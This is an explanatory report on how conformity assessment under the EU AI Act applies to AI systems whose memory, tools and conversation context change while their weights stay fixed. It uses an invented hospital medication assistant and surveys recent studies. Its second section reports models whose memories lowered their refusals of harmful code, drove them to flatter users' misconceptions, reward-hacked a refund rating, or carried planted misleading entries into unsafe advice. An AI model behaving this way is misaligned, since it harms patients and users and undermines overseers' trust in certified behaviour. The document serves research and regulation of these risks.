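# Certifying an AI system whose behaviour depends on mutable state

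## What does a certificate for an AI system cover, and what can change underneath it?

Conformity assessment is the procedure for showing that a product meets stated requirements before it goes on sale or into use. In the European Union, lifts, toys and medical devices already go through it, and the EU AI Act extends it to AI systems it classes as high-risk. A system that passes receives a certificate, which in the broad sense means any formal finding that people may use the system, including clearance or approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

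The procedure suits products that do not change after testing. Many AI systems now keep notes between sessions, look up documents that other people edit, and call outside software. These are forms of mutable state, which is everything outside the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) that persists or changes in use and affects the outputs. Even if the provider never changes the weights, the system can behave differently in its second year than in its first. Whether the certificate still holds is then partly a legal question and partly a statistical one.

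A hospital medication assistant, invented for this example but built from ordinary parts, answers questions from doctors and nurses about doses and drug interactions. It runs on one language model whose weights never change. It keeps a separate memory for each ward, where it records local habits and corrections from staff, and it consults a store of treatment guidelines. It uses one tool to read laboratory results and another to draft prescriptions for a doctor to sign. The certified rate of unsafe advice is below 1% of tasks. At 500 tasks a day, a 1% rate would mean five unsafe answers a day, and a 3% rate would mean fifteen. In EU terms, the company that develops and sells the assistant is the provider, and the hospital is the deployer.

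### Who assesses, and what they issue

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's international vocabulary, defines conformity assessment as "demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled". It classifies assessments by who performs them. A first party is the provider itself, a second party has a user's interest in the product (such as a purchaser), and a third party is independent of both. A provider's attestation about its own product is called a declaration, and only a third party's attestation counts as certification. Both have a scope, the range of objects or characteristics they cover.

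The AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. Who checks them depends on why the law calls the system high-risk. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) describes the different procedures. Providers of most systems on the Act's list of risky uses (Annex III, which includes education, employment and law enforcement) assess their own systems. They check their quality management system, compare the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirm that the design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. Providers of biometric systems may do the same only if they have fully applied the official standards or specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out assessments.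 AI in products that already have their own EU safety law (Annex I) goes through that law's procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added.

The medication assistant belongs to the Annex I group because it is a medical device that needs a third-party assessment. Its provider would go to a notified body for one combined review under both laws. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Council of the EU, 2026), delayed the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, expected in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that authorities could begin designating bodies for AI in early 2027 if legislators moved swiftly. Until then, the assistant's certificate is an ordinary medical device certificate.

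The Act lists what a notified body's certificate must contain. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency for AI supervision, reproduces the list in its guide for providers: the provider's name and address, the conclusions of the examination, any conditions for validity, and the data needed to identify the AI system. The last item is important because a version number is enough to identify the assistant's model, but it doesn't show what the Ward 4 memory contained during the tests.

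Certificates also expire. Under Article 44 of the EU AI Act, a certificate is valid for the period it states, up to five years for Annex I systems and four for Annex III systems. The provider can apply for extensions of up to the same length, each after a re-assessment. If the notified body finds that the system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate unless the provider corrects the fault in time. A substantial modification, roughly an unplanned change that affects compliance, requires a new assessment even if the certificate has not expired. Article 44 sets no expiry date for most Annex III systems, because their providers assess themselves and receive no certificate from a notified body.

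Medical device law also has a five-year limit, with yearly audits and unannounced visits in between, according to AESIA's guide. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic devices regulations* (2025) describes a plan to replace the limit with indefinite validity and periodic reviews in proportion to risk. The reforms were still proposals when experts discussed them at a 2026 industry conference, according to RAPS's *Convergence* (2026). Jacobs and colleagues, who analysed the Act before the Omnibus amended it, objected that several product-law procedures include no audit of the provider's quality management. The Omnibus, by contrast with the medical device proposal, slightly tightens the rules by adding a quality management assessment and periodic audits to the product route. Those audits mainly cover how the provider runs its organisation, though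 the auditors may test the AI system again.

### Certification, evaluation and audit

People use "evaluation", "audit" and "certification" loosely, but the differences affect what a hospital may conclude from each. An evaluation, which ISO/IEC calls a test, uses a set procedure to determine some characteristic of the system, such as how often the assistant recommends a dangerous dose on 2,000 sample cases. An audit gathers information and judges how far a product, process or whole management system meets requirements set beforehand. Certification is the last step, in which an independent body reviews such evidence and issues a statement that others rely on.

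Usage in AI research is less settled. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for those that also cover the developer's processes, but notes that earlier authors called both audits. This loose usage causes a practical problem with ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for which companies can now obtain certificates. The standard covers an organisation's system for managing AI and, as *CEDAR-42001* (2026) points out, does not certify the safety or security of any deployed system. A hospital that receives such a certificate learns that the provider's management of AI is in order, but nothing about the 1%.

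In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) argues that a benchmark score belongs to a model measured under one protocol, whereas a legal duty attaches to a deployment, which includes the model's prompts, tools, memory, limits and fallback. deVadoss therefore defines conformance as a failure rate under a declared mix of situations, with a stated confidence, scope and expiry. The claim holds for one frozen configuration of model version, prompts, tools, memory and resource limits, identified by a digital fingerprint. If the running system's fingerprint no longer matches, the claim no longer carries over automatically. deVadoss tested the accompanying mechanisms only on synthetic data, but the definition does not depend on those results. It is useful for the assistant because "fewer than 1%" has no meaning until someone names the tasks, the mix of patients and the configuration.

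### A simple model of state

Two equations describe a system of this kind:

$$y_t = f(\theta, c, s_t, x_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = g(s_t, x_t, y_t, e_t)$$

The output $y_t$ depends on the weights $\theta$, the settings $c$ (how much randomness the model uses, how long it may run), the state $s_t$ and the user's input $x_t$. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so $f$ gives a probability for each possible answer. The second equation describes how the state may change after each interaction, because of what the user wrote, what the system answered, or an outside event $e_t$ such as a new edition of a guideline.

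Suppose a nurse on the kidney ward tells the assistant to round doses down, and the assistant saves this as a note. A week later, a doctor on the same ward asks about a patient whose kidneys are healthy. The weights, settings and question are identical to those in a test case the assistant passed, but the state now includes the nurse's note, which may change the answer.

Researchers already separate these terms in experiments. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes a setup that varies only the contents of the memory, with the same system prompt, the same two tools and a fresh session for every question. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) treats the model as one variable and the agent's persona and memory as another, and runs three open-weight models under four conditions each. Both designs isolate $f$, so they don't measure $g$, the process by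 which a ward's memory gets its contents. In the first, the agent cannot write to its memory, and in the second, the researchers supplied the memory instead of letting it build up through use.

### The layers, and who can change them

For each part of the system, a certifier mainly needs to know who can change it, how often it changes, and whether the provider would notice. The table gives plausible answers for the medication assistant. Other systems will differ, mostly in how much control the deployer has.

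| Layer | Who can change it | How often | Can the provider see the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's developer | Never within one version | Yes, if the provider holds the weights; if another company hosts the model, only through that company's notices |
| System prompt (standing instructions) and settings | The provider, sometimes hospital IT staff | At each release | Yes, unless the hospital edits its own copy |
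| Retrieval store (the guidelines) | The hospital pharmacy, guideline publishers | Weekly or monthly | Only if the store reports its edits |
| Long-term memory (the ward notes) | The assistant itself, prompted by any user | Many times a day | Rarely; the notes may hold patient data that the hospital cannot share |
| Tool list | The provider or hospital IT staff | A few times a year | Yes, if installation goes through the provider |
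| Behaviour of the tools | The laboratory, software suppliers | At any time, often without notice | Usually no |
| Conversation context | The user, plus whatever the tools and documents return | With every message | Only from logs, afterwards |

Stored text affects an AI system's answers only when it reaches the model. *Memorix* (2026), a paper on coding agents, describes rule files that the software loads in full before the agent starts work, and ordinary workspace files that are loaded only if the agent chooses to open them. The ward notes could work either way. If they load every time, one bad note becomes part of the input for every answer on the ward. If the assistant chooses when to search for them, the same note can go unread for months and then affect a single answer, which makes it much harder to catch in a test.

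However, a system's memory may never change. In *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026), the agent's "long-term memory" is a summary that the software computes once, when it creates the agent, and doesn't change afterwards. The agent's store of 847 passages from legal texts is also built once, and the agent keeps no record of past cases. An assessor could treat nearly all of this as part of the fixed product. The word "memory" in a system's documentation is therefore weak evidence that the system's state changes, and the assessor has to ask how long each store lasts and who writes to it.

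Tool behaviour is the layer people most easily forget. Many drug doses depend on creatinine, a measure of kidney function. If the hospital laboratory switches its creatinine results from milligrams per decilitre to micromoles per litre, a normal value goes from about 1 to about 88. The tool's name, description and permissions stay the same, and so does everything the provider controls. A good model would probably detect a value that far out of range, but it would be less likely to detect the error from a new assay that reads 10% high.

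The amended AI Act helps providers somewhat by requiring a written agreement between them and the third parties that supply their models, tools and components. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless what they supply is a general-purpose AI model. The requirement applies only to suppliers, so it does not cover the nurse who teaches the assistant a shortcut.

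### A locked model in a changing system

Regulators have long distinguished locked systems, which keep the same algorithm until someone updates them, from adaptive ones, which change themselves in use. The medication assistant is locked by the usual test, which looks at the model. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind The Gap*, list a "learning-and-memory myth" among the recurring errors in official definitions of AI agents. They argue that a deployed agent runs on a frozen model and that its memory is stored text that the software puts back into the prompt. They are right about the mechanism, but this does not help the ward much. In the two equations, $\theta$ stays fixed while $g$ runs after every conversation. If staff get a different answer in June than they got in March, their system has adapted, whether or not its weights changed.

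It is unclear whether EU law treats such a system as one that learns. The Act's definition of an AI system mentions "adaptiveness after deployment", which could easily include a growing memory. Its rule on changes that a provider plans in advance refers to systems that "continue to learn", which less clearly includes one. (The FDA's counterpart to that rule is the predetermined change control plan.) The Omnibus also introduced technology codes for identifying which notified bodies are competent to assess which systems. One code covers systems that learn from their environment, under a heading that excludes generative AI, and separate codes cover generative and agentic systems. The assistant would fall under one of the latter, even though it takes in information from its environment every day. The codes determine who may assess the assistant and do not change its legal duties, but they suggest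 that the drafters had retraining in mind when they wrote about learning.

So did most experts until recently. Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *AI Impermanence*, interviewed machine-learning engineers, auditors and researchers about why assessments of AI go stale, and sorted the causes into accident, update and design. Their example of an accident is the grocery service Instacart, whose model for suggesting replacements for out-of-stock products fell from 93% to 61% accuracy in March 2020 because the pandemic had changed how people shopped. Change by design meant self-learning, which the interviewees considered rare. They reported that many organisations avoided retraining altogether to stay safe. The interviews took place in 2022, before agents with memories were common, and avoiding retraining does not stop such agents from changing. The assistant's provider has refused to retrain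 the model, but it could stop the ward memories from changing only by removing the feature that the wards wanted.

That leaves it unclear what exactly has been certified. If deVadoss's frozen configuration includes the memory's contents, the assistant stops matching its certificate when it writes its first note, probably on its first morning in use. If the certificate identifies only the model version, it can stay valid for five years even when the system's notes, guidelines and tools have all been replaced.

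## How much does behaviour change when only memory, tools or context change?

A certificate that identifies only the model version would do little harm if notes, documents and tools hardly affected the answers. Since September 2025, several groups have tested whether they do by keeping the weights fixed and asking the same questions with different memories, tools or conversations, mostly using simulated users. Their results range from no measurable change to a drop of 45 percentage points in refusals, for a coding agent that refused 99% of harmful requests before it built up a memory and 54% afterwards.

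A change to memory can be benign adaptation, accidental degradation or deliberate contamination. When the medication assistant notes that the children's ward wants doses in milligrams per kilogram, it is adapting as the hospital intended. When the kidney-ward nurse's note about rounding down affects the dose for a patient with healthy kidneys, the assistant's answers have degraded by accident. In deliberate contamination, someone plants false or harmful content so that the system will act on it later. All three work through the same stored text, so a system that can adapt can also degrade.

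### Variation when nothing changes

Language models can answer the same question differently on different tries, so a difference in answers after a change to memory, tools or context means little until one knows how much the answers vary without it. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every try and every variant.

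Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. The stricter score also reflects small changes in wording as well as chance, so it overstates how much the answer to one identical question varies. The researchers picked questions that at least one model had already got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, so a text-based assistant might well be steadier. Still, these models were not fully consistent even with no memory, no tools and only one question at a time.

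In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 the same questions again with no history. It abandoned 2.2% of its correct answers in science and medicine and 1.3% of its correct answers to moral questions. A shift of a point or two between configurations can therefore be chance, but a shift of 20 or 40 points is very unlikely to be.

### Memory that builds up through ordinary use

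Counting an agent's mistakes as its memory grows can mislead, because its tasks may change at the same time. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on 1,867 real messages from one mailbox at Enron, the energy company, in the period before its collapse. Safety violations increased both for the agent with memory and for one without it, because the emails were becoming more numerous and more sensitive.

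The researchers therefore separated the effect of the memory from the effect of the incoming messages. Every 200 interactions, they froze a copy of the memory and tested the agent with it on the same 40 messages, without letting the agent save anything from the test. They attributed a violation to the memory only if the same model answered the same message safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something the agent had retrieved. They repeated this for eight memory designs, using about 4,000 invented messages to a medical practice, about 4,000 to a university registrar, and the Enron mailboxes.

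On the invented messages, the violation rate rose to between 30% and 50% for designs that search widely through old material. It stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%, for a design that retrieves only recent messages. Rates on the Enron data were lower but followed the same pattern. In a typical failure, a diabetic patient asks about medication, and the agent retrieves another diabetic patient's records and copies them into the reply. No attacker is involved, and storage and retrieval both work as designed. The upward trend mostly remained when the researchers shuffled the messages, so it depends more on how much the memory holds than on the order in which the material arrived.

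These rates are too high to use as forecasts. The test messages came from a pool that had already caused a violation in a pilot run, although a random sample showed the same upward trend at lower rates. The automated judge also raised many false alarms. In an audit of 855 pairs of answers, the judge attributed 161 violations to memory, and a human annotator confirmed 81 of them. The annotator still labelled more answers unsafe with memory (177) than without it (83). Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that the judge's errors did not depend on how much the memory held, so they could inflate the rates but not create the trend.

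The same group also tested OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work on a developer's computer. They filled the agents' memory files with up to 20,000 tokens (word fragments) of routine and unrelated developer work, then checked whether the agents exposed planted passwords. Exposure rose with memory length in all seven combinations of model and platform. Claude Opus 4.6 showed the smallest increase. GPT-5.4's exposure rate reached 10% on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw, but with only 20 test tasks, those rates represent two failures and six.

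Memory can also make a model refuse harmful requests less often, even when the memory contains nothing harmful. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through ordinary software tasks for three rounds and save the strategies it learned. They then asked it for harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the saved strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat memories as references, not rules, raised refusals only to 66.9%. The experiment covers one model, and the saved strategies also made the prompt longer, which may by itself explain some of the drop.

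In another of their simulations, a customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers gave it ten test questions every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then collapsed. The logs showed that shortly before the collapse, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. Ten questions per test is a small sample, but the logs make this explanation plausible. If one rewarded mistake is enough to cause such a change, the medication assistant could fail a test it had passed a few days earlier.

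Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 sets of memories by hand, in which a shortcut had always earned good feedback, and gave them to seven models. The models behaved unsafely in 71.8% of cases on average, compared with none when they had no memory. GPT-5 had the lowest unsafe rate. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro had memories showing that reassurance pleased users, and it offered a person with a gunshot wound only comfort and a breathing exercise. The researchers designed the memories to encourage shortcuts, so the result shows that models can fail in this way but gives little evidence of how often such memories form in practice.

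### Memory that makes a model agree with its users

Staff sometimes hold mistaken beliefs, and an assistant with a memory may store them. Bensal and colleagues tested how such beliefs affect a model's answers, using 398 questions on science and medicine and 200 on moral choices. For each question, they generated a conversation in which a simulated user voices a plausible misconception. The model then received either the full conversation or only the notes that one of three commercial memory products had extracted from it. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly with no history.

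| What GPT-5.2 received before the question | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.3% | 1.0% |
| The full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The difference between the full conversation and the notes matters most because both come from the same exchange. Bensal and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to extraction, since the products tend to save what the user said and drop the assistant's correction. When the simulated user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate on moral questions fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. The other four model families showed the same weakness. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate on moral questions rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

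The moral questions probably make the problem look worse than it would be in a hospital, because their "correct" answers are the ones that match a strong consensus among crowd workers. In science and medicine the rise was about two points, which is small beside 41% but would be large for a system with a certified failure rate below 1%.

Memory also corrected mistakes. When the simulated user was right and the model had first been wrong, the stored notes led it to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of moral cases and 38% to 43% of scientific ones. The full conversation did so in 40% of the scientific cases, so the corrections there came from the user's information rather than the memory products. A provider that removed the memory to stop the errors would also lose these corrections, unless the staff repeated them.

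Bensal and colleagues tested real products with invented users. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, come closer to everyday use. For two weeks, 38 students at US colleges used the study's chatbot, averaging 90 queries each. Five models then answered requests for personal advice with and without the students' histories, and an automated judge recorded how often the advice failed to point out any wrongdoing by the person asking. Because the researchers generated these answers after the two weeks, the experiment did not measure a product in live service.

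A short profile summarising the student had the largest effect in three models, raising undue agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout showed no significant change with the profile but a 25% increase with the raw history. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either. Some of the effect did not depend on the user, since artificial conversations that came from no student also raised agreement by 15% in Llama 4 Scout and 9% in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

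Jain and colleagues also asked the students to rate political explanations from Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini. The explanations moved towards a student's own views only when the model could infer those views from the history. Some people would call this helpful personalisation and others would call it bias. An assessor would face the same difficulty with the ward notes, because measuring a change in behaviour does not show whether it is an improvement.

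### Biased feedback and planted memories

Anyone who can write to a system's memory, directly or through a document it reads, can in principle plant false content there. In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested how such content affects nine models by giving them memories that mixed accurate entries with misleading ones. The misleading entries were mostly true but left out a warning or overstated a conclusion. The models then answered 108 requests for advice, in areas such as health and finance, and carried out 83 tasks with tools. Each case had three rounds, and the software saved each answer to memory before the next round. In some runs, a simulated user also praised risky shortcuts and complained about caution.

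For the advice requests, the results in the paper's main table average 76% unsafe answers in the first round and 75% in the third without feedback. With biased feedback, the average rose from 76% to 86%. GPT-5 started much lower but rose more, from 49% to 59% without feedback and to 78% with it. Most of the harm from the misleading entries therefore appeared in the first round, and the saved answers added little until someone rewarded the bad ones. That matters for the assistant because staff under pressure may well prefer a quick answer to a careful one, without intending to corrupt anything.

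Xie and colleagues also ran some of the models without memory. Memory made a large difference on the advice requests, where Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers in 27% of first-round cases without it and 67% with it. It made almost no difference on the tool tasks, where Qwen3-32B acted unsafely in 78% of first-round cases without memory and 77% with it. Both of Qwen3-32B's figures rose to 89% by the third round, so the rise must come mostly from the tasks, which differ from round to round, rather than from the growing memory.

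When the researchers replaced their simple memory store with A-MEM, which organises notes in a more structured way, the first-round unsafe rate on tool tasks fell to 60% for Qwen3-32B and from 78% to 59% for Qwen3-Next-80B. On advice requests, both models did slightly worse with A-MEM than with the simple store. An assessor could not have predicted either result from the words "structured memory" in the documentation.

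All of these runs used simulated users and deliberately difficult cases, so they show how strongly models can respond to bad memories but not how often bad memories occur. A misleading note has the same effect on the model whether an attacker or a tired nurse wrote it, but the source matters to the provider, because a check on what may enter the memory has to stop both.

### Longer conversations

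Context changes with every message, even in a system that keeps no memory between conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes an experiment by Laban and colleagues, who revealed the details of school mathematics problems over several messages instead of all at once. All 15 models they tested did substantially worse, largely because they guessed at missing details and tried to answer too early. The 2026 paper found that removing the models' own earlier replies from the conversation partly restored performance. Some of the decline therefore comes from the models' own mistakes, which stay in the context and degrade later replies.

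*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compared several methods of retrieving documents for a model to consult, using questions that require combining facts. Retrieval improved the answers overall, but every method still lost accuracy when the question was split across several messages, and the method that did best on complete questions lost the most. A test that puts each question in one message could therefore lead a provider to choose the wrong method.

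Similar losses appear when the user keeps asking for changes. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six models on 542 eight-turn programming tasks. In 40% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model, some behaviour that had worked earlier broke, and later turns rarely restored it. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), the simulated user revised the request partway through, and accuracy fell by up to about 30% relative to the single-message version. The models tested included GPT 5.1 and 5.5.

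The closest match to the medication assistant is *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 later in the conversation, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. However, the follow-ups are different questions from the opening ones and may be harder. The experiments with mathematics problems, retrieval and revised requests each compared the conversation with a single-message version of the problem, so they are better evidence that the conversation itself causes the decline.

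Context length also affects safety behaviour, but in no consistent direction. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, gave four models harmful tasks to carry out with tools and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. With random padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results section. GPT-5 refused most requests at every length. GPT-4.1-nano's success on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, so its higher refusal rate was not a gain in safety. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of the extra refusals.

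Some parts of the context have little effect on behaviour. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B, a small model, had to keep track of a setting that switched seven times in sixteen turns. Letting the model reason before each answer, an option the provider controls, cut its violation rate by 24 percentage points. Keeping the earlier reasoning in the conversation changed the rate by only 2.8 points.

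### Tools and the software around the model

Users usually reach a model through a scaffold, the software that decides what the model sees, in what order, and what happens to its output. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six leading models on four safety benchmarks, first directly and then inside three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers in total. Under the plan Gringras had registered in advance, a difference within two percentage points would count as no meaningful effect.

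Two of the scaffolds stayed within that margin. One made the model alternate between reasoning and acting, and the other had several copies of the model work together. Each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The remaining scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends them to separate copies of the model, and merges the results. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points. Much of that decline seems to come from the splitting step. The benchmark questions were often multiple-choice, and this step usually left out the answer options, so the copies were answering a different kind of question. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that changing only the format, from multiple-choice to open-ended, moved safety scores by about 5 to 20 points.

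Some models changed much more than the average. On a benchmark for undue agreement with the user, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, with identical questions. Gringras concludes that each configuration needs its own test. Claude Opus 4.6 built most of the test software and was also one of the models tested, an obvious weakness that Gringras acknowledges. The finding about map-reduce held when Gringras left that model out.

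Shao and colleagues studied agents that write their own tools and reuse them later. In 25 pairs of tasks, eight models acted unsafely on an average of 65.5% of the second tasks, either because the tool had a security flaw or because the agent used a sound tool carelessly. The study didn't test the agents on the second task without a saved tool, so this figure doesn't show how much the saved tools changed their behaviour. When the researchers offered agents public software projects with hidden malicious code, even the most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of them. When explicitly told to check for safety first, that model refused 69%.

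Their workflow experiment does compare a system before and after a change. Over 20 rounds, an optimisation program revised the workflow of a coding system built on Qwen2.5-72B, solely to improve its scores on ordinary programming problems. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The new workflow generated three answers and kept the "best" one, which for a harmful request tended to be the most detailed and therefore the most usable. The same change would have looked like a routine quality improvement in a provider's release notes.

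## What does a test of a fresh system prove about a used one?

Tests measure how an AI system behaves in states that the tester set up, but a certificate also has to cover states that users will create later. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, names three conditions for basing such a certificate on test results: there must be enough tests, the test cases must resemble real use, and a pass must reflect a general property of the system rather than familiarity with the test items. A provider can meet the first by running more tests. A growing memory mainly undermines the second, because the system soon leaves the states that the provider tested.

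### Failure rates and conformance claims

A failure rate always belongs to a mix of situations. If a system meets situation $c$ in a share $q_c$ of its tasks and fails there with probability $p_c$, its overall failure rate is

$$\bar p(q)=\sum_c q_c\,p_c$$

Suppose 90% of the medication assistant's tasks are routine dose questions, which it gets wrong 0.3% of the time, and 10% concern drug interactions, which it gets wrong 2.3% of the time. Its overall error rate is 0.5%. If interactions rise to 30% of tasks, the error rate becomes 0.9%, although the assistant has not changed.

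deVadoss builds this dependence into a formal conformance claim. The table shows its main parts, with values that the assistant's provider might choose.

| Part of the claim | Example for the medication assistant |
|---|---|
| Configuration, with a digital fingerprint | Model version, prompts, tools and limits, with empty ward memories |
| Declared mix | 90% dose questions, 10% interaction questions |
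| Failure threshold | 1% of tasks |
| Certification level | At most a 5% chance of certifying a system that fails 1% of the time or more |
| Monitoring level | At most a 5% chance of a false alarm during use |
| Horizon | 180,000 tasks, about a year at 500 a day |
| Fallback | The ward pharmacist answers instead |

The claim ends when the horizon is reached, monitoring raises an alarm, or the running system no longer matches the fingerprint. The fallback then takes over. Because deVadoss's numerical studies are all synthetic, the framework's support comes from proofs about simplified systems.

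### How a 0.5% failure rate becomes 1.6%

The provider runs 2,000 test tasks with empty ward memories and finds ten unsafe answers, or 0.5%. The true rate could be higher, since ten may have been a lucky count. The standard remedy is the exact (Clopper–Pearson) upper limit, which is the rate $U$ at which ten or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{10}\binom{2000}{i}U^i(1-U)^{2000-i}=0.05$$

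The solution is about 0.85%, so the assistant passes. It would also have passed with twelve failures, but not with thirteen. If the tasks are independent draws from the declared mix, a system with a true failure rate of 1% or more has at most a 5% chance of being certified.

Now suppose the true rate with fresh memories is exactly 0.5%. After some months, 20% of sessions run with ward notes that raise the failure rate to 6%, and the other 80% still fail 0.5% of the time. The deployed rate is

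$$0.8\times0.5\%+0.2\times6\%=1.6\%$$

At 500 tasks a day, that is eight unsafe answers instead of two or three. The test was sound and the weights have not changed, yet the assistant now fails at more than 1.5 times the rate its certificate allows. The 6% figure is an assumption.

deVadoss proves a limit on how far the two rates can differ. Let $\hat q$ be the mix in the test and $q^*$ the mix in use. Then

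$$|\bar p(\hat q)-\bar p(q^*)|\le \mathrm{TV}(\hat q,q^*)\,(p_{\max}-p_{\min})$$

TV is the total variation distance, the share of tasks that would have to move between situations to turn one mix into the other. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between each situation's shares in the two mixes. The second factor is the highest failure rate minus the lowest.

The bound follows from writing the difference between the overall rates as $\sum_c(\hat q_c-q^*_c)\,p_c$. Both sets of shares add up to 1, so their differences add up to zero, and subtracting the same constant from every $p_c$ leaves the sum unchanged. If that constant is the midpoint between $p_{\max}$ and $p_{\min}$, every resulting value is at most half the spread in absolute value. The absolute differences between the shares add up to twice TV, and multiplying this total by half the spread gives the bound.

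For the assistant, the test mix is 100% fresh states and the mix in use is 80% fresh and 20% altered, so the total variation distance (TV) is 0.2. Multiplying this by the spread of 5.5 percentage points gives a bound of 1.1 points, which equals the difference between 0.5% and 1.6%. This calculation treats the memory state as part of the situation, whereas deVadoss places it in the configuration. Treating it as part of the situation means a claim can remain valid after new notes are added, but someone has to declare how often each kind of memory will occur.

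The fresh-state test measures neither factor in the bound. If the provider knows only that 20% of sessions will use altered memories, all of those sessions could fail, and the deployed failure rate could be as high as 20.4%. If the provider also knows that sessions with altered memories fail 6% of the time, it can calculate that the assistant's overall failure rate passes 1% once those sessions make up about 9% of the total.

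### Untested states

More fresh-state tests would not help. With 20,000 tests and 100 failures, the upper limit falls from 0.85% to about 0.59%, while the deployed rate stays at 1.6%. As Kaur points out, even a perfect result on one set of cases puts no upper limit on failures in another without an assumption that links the two. All the failures could be in cases that the tests almost never cover but users constantly encounter.

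Suppose the tests never reach a region that makes up a share $\rho$ of real use. The system could handle everything there correctly or fail every time, and the test results would be the same either way. The overall failure rates in these two cases differ by $\rho$, so any single estimate is wrong by at least $\rho/2$ in one of the two cases. deVadoss uses a corresponding result for decisions: the worst-case regret (the extra loss from not knowing which case holds) is at least $\rho/2$, however precise the tests are elsewhere. If the untested region covers 20% of use, this lower bound is 10 percentage points, ten times the assistant's threshold.

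A test can also sample a region too rarely to measure its failure rate. In one of deVadoss's synthetic studies, a group with 1% of the traffic fails 15% of the time and everyone else 2%. The system still passes a 400-case audit against a 5% threshold 85% of the time. A separate guarantee for that group would take 31,200 cases in all, because only one case in a hundred comes from it. The same problem applies to the medication assistant's wards, since each has its own memory. A ward with 5% of the tasks would get about 100 of the 2,000 tests. Even if the assistant passed all 100, the upper limit on its failure rate for that ward would be 2.95%.

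Testing every possible memory is infeasible. If a ward could hold any combination of 50 possible notes, there would be about $10^{15}$ memories, and a million tests a second would take 36 years to try each one once. Real notes are free text, so the true number is far larger.

The natural reply is that most of these memories probably behave alike, and a provider could test a few examples of each kind. Engineers of nuclear safety software face a similar problem with rare kinds of emergency. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out what happens when the mix of emergencies in use differs from the mix in testing. If no test fails, a cautious upper limit on the failure rate is

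$$\max_i\left(\frac{p_i}{n_i}\right)\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of real use in class $i$ (rather than a failure probability, as it was above), $n_i$ is the number of tests in that class, and $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. The class with the fewest tests relative to its share of use therefore determines the limit.

In their example, 3,000 failure-free tests give an upper limit of 0.1% on the failure rate at 95% confidence, but one of the five classes has only six of those tests. If that class grows from 0.2% of real use to 10.2%, the limit rises to 4%. Adding 300 tests in that class lowers it to 0.22%, and adding 300 in every class returns it to 0.1%. A provider that can name the kinds of memory its system will form can therefore protect the certificate with a moderate amount of extra testing.

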